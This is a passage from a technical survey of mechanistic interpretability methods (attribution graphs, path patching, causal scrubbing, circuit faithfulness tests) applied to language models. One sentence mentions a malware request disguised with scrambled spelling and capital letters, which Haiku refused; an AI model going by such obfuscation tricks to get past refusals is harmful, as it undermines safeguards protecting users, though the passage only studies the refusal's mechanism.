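On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and measured the activity of downstream features. They used constrained patching over three layers, starting with the layer where the ablated feature reads from the residual stream. The rank correlation between the ablated feature's influence on a downstream feature in the graph and the relative change in that downstream feature's activity averaged 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse.

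This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence which others. But some of the agreement is built in, because the comparison includes pairs with direct edges. Both quantities also ignore signs, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs correctly predict if one feature excites or inhibits another.

In a related test, a feature's influence was a better predictor of how much ablating it would change the model's output probabilities than either its direct edge to the output or the size of its activation, so the longer paths contain useful information.

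In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in 18L and in its whole local replacement model, at a single token position and with attention frozen, and compared how the activations changed at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two resulting changes was about 0.8. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, whereas predicting no change would give an error of 1. These figures are consistent with changes of equal length, for which a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a normalized squared error of $2-2\cdot0.8=0.4$.

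The errors compound over the following layers. The direction of the predicted change gradually gets worse, while its size can become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in size, because in 18L the denominator grows when a perturbation makes the stream longer. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest version it then grew slightly faster.

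These results are worse than the case studies in the same paper suggest, partly because the case studies test less precise predictions. In most of these studies, Ameisen and colleagues change a whole group of related features, called a supernode, and check only whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction. They also try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

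Researchers also often have to change features by more than their full activation. Setting a group of features to zero may barely alter the answer, so they set it to the negative of its original value or to a larger negative multiple. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG", multiplying the activation of the only feature in the "say _A" group by −1 had little effect on the answer, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. If the system were linear, a factor of −5 would have six times the effect of removing the feature. But a transcoder feature is never negative on a real input, so a response at −5 is only indirect evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength.

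Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The rest may lie in other features or in the error terms, and self-repair may offset some of their effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) likewise found that most cross-layer transcoder features had no effect when ablated one at a time. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

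### The case of 36 + 59

The addition example shows how specific the successful predictions are. In Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=", one path computes the last digit and another estimates the size of the result. The last-digit path runs from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a lookup feature for "6 + 9", and then to features for sums ending in 5. The other path combines a number near 30 with one near 59 and leads to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two paths activate a feature for sums ending in 95.

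There is an independent reason to expect the lookup step. A feature's input is a sum of one part from each number, so for any feature

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the two terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The same limit applies to any neuron that adds its inputs and then applies a threshold, so the model probably also needs an intermediate step.

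Ameisen and colleagues set one group of features at a time to the negative of its original value.

| Group reversed | Effect on the two paths | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact | 91 |
| First number near 30, or second near 59 | Size path suppressed, last-digit path intact | – |
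| "6 + 9" lookup | – | Spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | – | Spread over a wider range |

The separation into two paths is the strongest result. The effect on the lookup feature is nearly automatic, unlike the effects on the later sum features and the answer. The wrong answers 98 and 91 still begin with 9, as the graph predicts.

The last digits fit less well. The 98 looks as though the model added 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. The graph doesn't specify what will replace a reversed feature, so neither digit confirms or refutes the graph.

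### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph that treats attention patterns as fixed omits how the model computes them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". The graph links this output to the earlier "Sally", but not to the "Aunt" before it, which would lead an induction head to attend to that "Sally".

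The same happens with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. Haiku answers "B", for 1945. The graph traces this answer to features at the tokens after "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that the answer depends on them. They report many cases where this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". Their standard patching experiments can't reveal the omission either, because these experiments freeze the same attention patterns.

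Error terms also leave gaps in the graph. They influence later nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal. Error terms also stay constant when researchers perturb the local replacement model, although the real difference between the MLP and the transcoder would change with their inputs.

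The graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For instance, Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about a familiar person. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features have an activation of zero, so any edge from them has a weight of zero. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing questions about familiar people with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin". Finding the relevant inactive features from a single prompt is difficult because there are tens of millions of candidates.

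### Replications on open models

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of Haiku, so outside researchers couldn't repeat the original experiments. But in May 2025, the company released software for making attribution graphs of open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Later that year, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations published replications and extensions.

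Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examines a GPT-2 task involving years, for which researchers had already found a circuit. It reports that cross-layer transcoders could find interesting structure with little guidance, but also mentions hints that they may break the mechanism down differently than the model does.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and used it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Their transcoders explained 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, and the replacement score was about 0.8. So the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's models or code. But these scores measure how much of a graph consists of features, not whether the original model responds to an intervention as the graph predicts.

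*DifFRACT* (2026) runs a similar causal test on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. It builds attribution graphs with per-layer transcoders and compares influence with ablation effects for pairs of the top 30 features. It runs the ablations in the original model because perturbations of the replacement model are consistent with the graph by definition. The agreement was comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found, although the two tests differ in their details.

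*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports the largest set of interventions, 44,596 swaps on Gemma 2 2B with a public cross-layer transcoder. Attention could change in response to each swap, so the effects predicted by direct edges were not guaranteed to occur. In one group of prompts, the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features they had labelled as belonging to one example, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin, amplified those belonging to another, and checked whether the model now gave the other example's answer.

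As controls, they either changed the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers, or changed the most influential features in the graph up to the same total influence.

| Questions | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
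| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The controls show that the meaning of the changed features matters, not just their number or influence. A feature can strongly influence an answer without distinguishing Austin from other capitals.

However, success required strong interventions. Birardi and Paulo amplified the new features by a factor of 20, searched for a better factor if that failed, and counted the best of seven combinations of groups. The controls had the same kind of search, so this doesn't explain the difference between the columns. But such large changes don't test whether edge weights are the right size. The swaps also don't always test a chain. Amplifying the features that promote "Austin" could redirect the answer even if there were no path from Dallas through Texas. Changing all three groups together was the best choice for only 15% of the pairs of states.

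### Tracing circuits through neurons

Tracing pathways through the original model's own neurons may avoid problems caused by the substitute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using relevance patching to score the MLP neurons. Because the nodes are parts of the model, there is no reconstruction error.

They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement by mean-ablating everything outside them in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect circuit faithfulness, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features did no better. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neuron activations, a choice that makes circuits about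 100 times larger.

The connections passed a similar test. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues kept about a tenth of the possible edges and still preserved over 80% of the behaviour. They got the best scores by blocking routes through intermediate MLPs, so that they measured only each edge's direct effect.

Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's best-known example of two-step reasoning, in which a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups that matched those in Anthropic's graph: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed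 the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

Two different methods found similar groups in two different models, so the intermediate step is less likely to be an artifact of transcoders. The evidence has some of the same weaknesses as before, since the researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions and adjusted the intervention strength for each group. Freezing the attention patterns also still leaves out how the model computes them.

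Arora and colleagues point out that *Circuit Tracing* lacks an obvious comparison. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons, but only after setting every neuron below a certain activation to zero. They didn't report what their tracing method would find if they removed the transcoder and left all the neurons unchanged. Without that comparison on the same model and prompts, it is unclear whether the transcoder's more interpretable features justify the risk that it works differently from the model.

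## Which tests can confirm or refute a claim about a pathway?

An intervention refutes a claim about a pathway if the claim predicts a result that doesn't occur. Confirming a claim is harder because different mechanisms can predict the same result. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling a magnetized iron filing from an unmagnetized one that looks and weighs the same, which requires a magnet. An experiment likewise supports a claim only to the extent that its result would have been different if the claim were false.

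### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues claim that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act on the queries of the name movers. To test this for one head, such as 8.6, they have to change its contribution to those queries while leaving the signal along all other routes unchanged. They use an IOI sentence and the matching ABC sentence, which has three unrelated names.

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all activations.
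2. Run the IOI sentence again, replacing head 8.6's output with the one from the ABC sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original output, but let the MLPs and normalization respond.
3. From this run, save the queries that the name movers would compute at the end of the sentence.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time with the saved queries inserted, and let everything after them respond.
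5. Compare the logit difference with the original one, and average over at least 200 pairs of sentences.

Only heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 caused a marked drop. Patching all four together also shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", as the claim predicts. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the name movers' keys and values in the same way. They reasoned that the values simply copy the names, and that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. So the experiment shows that the queries matter, but it doesn't rule out a role for the keys and values.

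The result also depends on which components are allowed to respond. Since the MLPs respond in step 2, the "direct" connection includes routes through any MLPs in between. Later heads respond in step 4, so backup heads can hide part of the effect.

Wang and colleagues also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that changed the repeated name, its position, or both. The table gives the logit differences.

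| Name information | Original position information | Inverted position information |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They approximate these logit differences as $2.31p+0.99t$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position information and −1 for the inverted, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Inverting the name information lowers the logit difference by 1.78 in one column and by 2.17 in the other, so the effects of the two kinds of information are nearly additive.

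### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to claims about any number of paths. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a residual stream. The input $x$ reaches the output by four paths, so they write it four times and give each copy its own label:

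$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0 .$$

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test the claim that the path through both layers doesn't matter, we replace $x_3$ with another input and keep the other three copies fixed. If the claim is true, the output should stay the same.

For a longer list of paths, every path that the hypothesis treats as unimportant receives the other input. Let $U$ be the average absolute change in the output or loss when only those paths change, and $T$ the average when all paths change. The proportion explained is $1-U/T$.

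Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to two induction heads in a small attention-only model with two layers. The textbook account says that a previous token head supplies the induction head's keys, while its queries and values come straight from the token embeddings. This account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the prediction loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing the heads to match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%.

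They then looked at the tokens where the hypothesis did worst. One of the two heads also seemed to repeat earlier tokens regardless of what had come before them, and adding the paths for this raised the figure to 73.5%. The textbook mechanism may well be real, but it leaves out most of what these heads do. Each added path also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, and the claim that every path matters always explains 100%.

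Even a perfect score doesn't show that a list of paths is complete. If five identical components vote and the majority decides, any three of them reproduce the output perfectly. To test whether their circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were random or all had the same role. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

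### Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

Path patching tests where information flows but not what the information is. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. The researcher states which property of the input each important component depends on. The test then replaces each component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen input that shares this property. It takes everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant from unrelated random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claims about which inputs are equivalent. Path patching needs only two inputs at a time, so it takes less compute.

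The S-inhibition results refute the claim that these heads pass on only the position of the first "John". If the claim were true, replacing the heads' outputs with those from a sentence with other names in the same positions would not change the logit difference. Instead, the difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Position still has a larger effect than the name.

An interchange intervention tests a prediction about how the output will change, whereas causal scrubbing tests a prediction that it will stay the same. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions as part of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. For the description to be correct, interventions on the algorithm's variables must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network's activations.

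*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task from Geiger's work as an example. The input consists of two pairs of items, and the answer is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm first computes $L$, whether the first pair matches, and $R$, whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether $L=R$. For the input $(a,a,b,c)$, $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is "false". If we replace $L$ with its value from a second input whose first pair differs, both variables are false and the algorithm's answer becomes "true". If certain activations in the network represent $L$, copying them from the run on the second input into the run on the first should also change the network's answer to "true". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the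 algorithm's.

A variable such as $L$ may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for an orthogonal matrix that rotates or reflects the activation vector so that a few chosen coordinates represent the variable. It trains this matrix to make the patched network agree with the algorithm, so high accuracy could come from the network or from the trained matrix.

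### Why the map needs a restriction

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as with finite strings of text.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
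- At every layer, some activation vector can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons at successive layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain why the result holds. If every input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table and assign any variable any value on each input. After an interchange, the map has to turn the mixed coordinates back into an activation vector. Since some vector produces each output, the map can be built to return one that gives the answer the algorithm requires, so the agreement comes from the map.

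The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely satisfy the second. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

Their experiments suggest that suitable maps can also be learned. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple IOI algorithm, whose one inner variable records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training for the 410-million-parameter model, even though that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model.

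These accuracies come from held-out test cases, so testing on new inputs isn't enough to expose the problem. The experiments didn't succeed with every algorithm, though. On the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that only copies the first part of the input, even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

The test is therefore informative only if the map is restricted in some way. Researchers usually require it to be linear, and the contrast between random and trained models suggests that this restriction makes the test informative. But linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and there is evidence that they store some concepts nonlinearly, so a network may still compute the variable in another form when no linear map fits. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful control,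 because a good fit there can only come from the map. Path patching between whole heads avoids the issue because it has no map to train.

### Can a patch work through a route the network never uses?

Even a linear map can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching only some directions in an activation vector (a subspace) can produce the expected change in output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway".

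A small example shows how. Let the input $x$ be 1 or −1, and let the network compute

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=h_3+2h_2 .$$

In unpatched runs, the output equals $x$ and gets this value from $h_3$. The first coordinate also equals $x$ but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero in these runs. If we take the run with $x=1$ and patch the direction $(1,1,0)$ with its value from the run with $x=-1$, $h$ changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(0,-1,1)$. The output $y$ becomes $1-2=-1$, exactly as if the input had changed, even though $h_3$, the coordinate that normally carries the information, stays the same.

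Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is so broad that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches. The example above shows only that the problem is possible, not how often it occurs in trained models.

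Without settling that dispute, one can check a particular patch by removing the component of the patched direction that later layers cannot read, then repeating the experiment. If the original direction carried the information in ordinary runs, the effect should remain. In the example, this leaves the direction $(0,1,0)$, along which the two runs don't differ, so the effect disappears.

A wider objection to interventions is that they create activations the network never has on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds such activations with three common methods: patching along an average difference between two conditions, editing features of a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. It measures divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is how far one set of points must be moved to match another. Patched activations were farther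 from natural ones than natural activations were from each other, even where the patches had the expected effect on behaviour.

The objection applies widely, but it doesn't show that the conclusions are wrong. If later layers respond linearly all the way from the natural activation to the patched one, an unusual value doesn't distort the result. But a patch that crosses a threshold no real input crosses can give a misleading result, even if it changes the activation only slightly.

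### What should replace the original value?

The replacement value affects both how unnatural the resulting state is and which question the experiment answers. Suppose a component's output $c$ is 3 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the network's output is $c^2$. The table shows how different replacements change the network's output on a prompt with $c=3$, where the original output is 9.

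| Replacement | New $c$ | New output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Resampled from a prompt of the other kind | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Resampled from all prompts, on average | 3 or 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Optimized constant | 2.24 | 5 | 4 |

The optimized constant minimizes the average squared error over both kinds of prompt. Using it avoids overstating the component's importance because of a badly chosen constant. But the component never outputs this constant, 2.24, or its mean. Only resampling uses values that occur on real inputs, although they may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the run.

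Zero ablation also removes information that is the same on every prompt, while a mean or resampled value preserves it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in a model compiled with Tracr that computes what share of the preceding characters are "x". One connection in the model carries only token positions, which don't vary between inputs, so it belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three automatic circuit-finding methods based on resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model and on a second compiled one, but they recovered the circuits perfectly when Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuits.

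Random noise can also destroy more information than the researcher intends. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continues with a number 88.1% of the time. The rate fell to 26.9% when they replaced the outputs of all attention heads with outputs from a noisy version of the prompt. It stayed at 88.1% when the replacement outputs came from a prompt containing another number. The noise evidently removed the information that a number was present, as well as which number it was.

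The design of an ablation test strongly affects a circuit's measured faithfulness. Miller and colleagues list six design choices: the size of the components, whether to ablate components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. No two of seven earlier studies made all the same choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. When they used the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they ablated with resampled values instead of means, and when they ablated at every token position instead of the specified ones. The score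 also rose with the number of ABC sentences used to compute the means.

The score also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Averaging the ratios for individual prompts instead gives higher scores. Some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. But the scores of ordinary prompts also varied widely, so an average of 87% doesn't mean that the circuit reproduces 87% of the behaviour on a typical prompt.

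### Statistical tests of circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), developed statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
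- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
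| Variable names in Python documentation, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference. With too few prompts, a bad circuit could pass, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

Easier tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them, which shows at the 5% significance level that it does better than 90% of random circuits. The IOI circuit and the circuit for later years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, although a random circuit of that size will usually lack some connection that the task needs.

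The circuits also contain connections that don't seem to be needed. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for later years, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

Damage from removal was a less reliable measure. For all four circuits found in trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections outside it. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing the circuit alone when the removed values were replaced with values from altered prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation.

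*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit is an estimate. It depends on the sampled prompts, the perturbations and the rule for selecting connections, yet researchers seldom report its uncertainty. Suppose a connection's effect averages 0.10 logits with a standard deviation of 0.40 across prompts, and the search keeps connections whose estimated average effect is above 0.05. With 16 prompts, the standard error is $0.40/\sqrt{16}=0.10$, so the search would miss this connection about 31% of the time. With 1,600 prompts, the standard error is 0.01 and the search would almost never miss it. Repeating the search on new samples and counting how often each connection appears would reveal this instability.

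### A protocol for a chain from A to B to C to a token

Suppose a decomposition contains a chain from component A through B and C to a token's logit, with weights of 0.5, 2 and 0.6. A's output is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. If the weights describe causal effects, changing A's output from 2 to 0 on the original prompt should lower B by 1, C by 2 and the logit by 1.2. Before running any intervention, the researcher should write down these predicted changes, the replacement value, the prompts and the size of error that would count as a failure.

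| Experiment | Linear prediction for the logit | Example of a result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace A along the chain | −1.2 | −0.1: the chain has little effect |
| Move A only halfway, from 2 to 1 | −0.6 | −0.1: a threshold lies between the two values |
| Restore A along the chain in the altered run | +1.2 | +0.3: an interaction of 0.9 with the background |
| Also remove a parallel pathway D, with a contribution of 0.5 | −1.7 | −2.5: A and D can replace each other |

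The first experiment records B's output computed from the changed A, then C's output from the changed B, then the logit from the changed C, while everything outside the chain keeps its original value. B's response may be nearly guaranteed if attention is frozen, so the responses of C and the logit are what matter. A second run repeats the experiment but lets all later components respond. If the drop in the logit shrinks from 1.2 in the first run to 0.4 in the second, the chain carried the signal but other components compensated for most of its loss.

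When the strength of A is varied, it should stay mostly within the range seen on real prompts. An effect that appears only at several times the normal activation is little evidence about the original run. Restoring A in the altered run tests its effect against one other background, and prompts that change a different part of the sentence can provide more backgrounds.

Researchers who remove A and D together should also measure the effect of removing D alone. If removing D alone has an effect of 0.5 and removing both has an effect of only 1.2, the two pathways may carry the same signal. A backup may have no effect while A is intact, so the candidates for D should include components with small contributions.

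The random comparison pathways should run through the same layers and have contributions of similar size. Otherwise, the chain's effect may be larger only because its components write larger vectors. If the chain's effect is larger than that of each of 100 such pathways, this is evidence that its particular connections matter. If many of them also lower the logit by about 1.2, the prediction was right but not specific to this chain.

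Finally, the researcher should repeat the tests on prompts that weren't used to find the chain or choose the strength of the intervention. Putting new names in an old template is a weak test, because the mechanism may depend on the sentence structure. It is better to design prompts based on the proposed mechanism. The IOI circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the other name. In one example, the added sentence says that Mary had a good day, just before John gives the milk away. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues had correctly predicted from the circuit which change would cause errors, though not how many.

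## Can a decomposition be built so that its pathways pass intervention tests?

The tests in the previous section check a finished decomposition. Researchers can also try to build one that will pass them. They can give each interaction its own term instead of freezing one side of it, or they can train the decomposition on how the model responds to changes. If they train it this way, the value of passing a test depends on how much the test differs from the training.

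### Attention scores as pairs of features

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this step for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each layer as a sum of feature vectors. A head's attention score before the softmax multiplies the stream at the query position by the stream at the key position. It therefore splits into pairs:

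$$x_q^{T}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\left(v_i^{T}W_{QK}\,v_j\right).$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their vectors. The sum also includes a bias and a reconstruction error on each side.

Because each term belongs to a pair, the formula doesn't count an interaction twice, as separate credits for the two features would.

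The number of terms grows quadratically with the number of active features. With 100 active features on each side, plus the bias and error, there are $102^2=10{,}404$ terms for a single head and a single pair of tokens. Kamath and colleagues call the method somewhat brute-force and inspect only the largest terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also attributes attention scores to features and measures how much of the score the features leave unexplained.

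To connect a score with the rest of a graph, one also needs to know which heads carry an edge. Between features in distant layers, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by drawing edges only between adjacent layers. The share of head $h$ in an edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is then

$$a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{T}O_hV_h\,v_s\right)A_h(p_s,p_t),$$

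where $O_hV_h$ is the head's OV matrix and $A_h(p_s,p_t)$ is its attention from the target's position to the source's. The price is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that attend to "Sally" respond to features for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features only where the chosen heads compute their keys. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their patterns aren't frozen, as in the Hydra effect.

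They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they do not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries shifted the attention of both groups as predicted and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

The autoencoders were trained without interventions, so these tests don't repeat the training. The change in a head's score follows from the formula, but the changes in attention and in the model's answer don't. Attention to a token also depends on the other tokens' scores, because the softmax normalizes across them. The results are good evidence that the features control where these heads attend. They don't show that the terms have the right sizes, since Kamath and colleagues chose the strength of each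 intervention and checked for a shift in the expected direction.

### Bilinear layers

An MLP layer can have the same pairwise form if someone builds the model that way. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, like the SwiGLU layers in Llama 3 but without the Swish function on the gate. Each output is then

$$y_a=\sum_n P_{an}\,(Wx)_n\,(Vx)_n=\sum_{i,j}B^{a}_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j,\qquad B^{a}_{ij}=\sum_n P_{an}W_{ni}V_{nj}.$$

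Pearce and colleagues studied such layers in 2024. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) classifies that work as an attempt to build models whose weights are interpretable by design.

The coefficients are the same for every input. We can average $B^a_{ij}$ with $B^a_{ji}$ to make the matrix symmetric, and then a change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by exactly

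$$2x^{T}B^{a}\delta+\delta^{T}B^{a}\delta .$$

When $x$ moves from 3 to 4 in $y=x\cdot x$, the predicted change in $y$ is $6+1=7$. This is correct, unlike the earlier predictions from the frozen form and the gradient.

With an input of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, each output has 295,296 distinct coefficients, and a layer with 768 outputs has about 227 million. The eigenvectors $e_k$ of $B^a$ give a shorter form, $y_a=\sum_k\lambda_k(e_k\cdot x)^2$, with only 768 terms for each output. But stacking layers increases the number of coefficients further, because a second bilinear layer produces products of four inputs and a third produces products of eight.

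The formula is just another way of writing a single bilinear layer, so changing the layer's input can't refute it. A useful test would keep only the largest terms and check whether they still predict the effect of a change after it has passed through several layers, with attention and normalization recomputed.

### Matching the response to small changes

Most existing models don't have bilinear layers, so researchers often replace their MLPs with transcoders, which can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on the absolute value network to see when this happens. On random inputs, they learned the network's own solution almost exactly. He then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

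$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

This is the kind of whole-vector feature described earlier. Whether such features formed depended on how often the point was repeated multiplied by how strongly training favoured sparsity.

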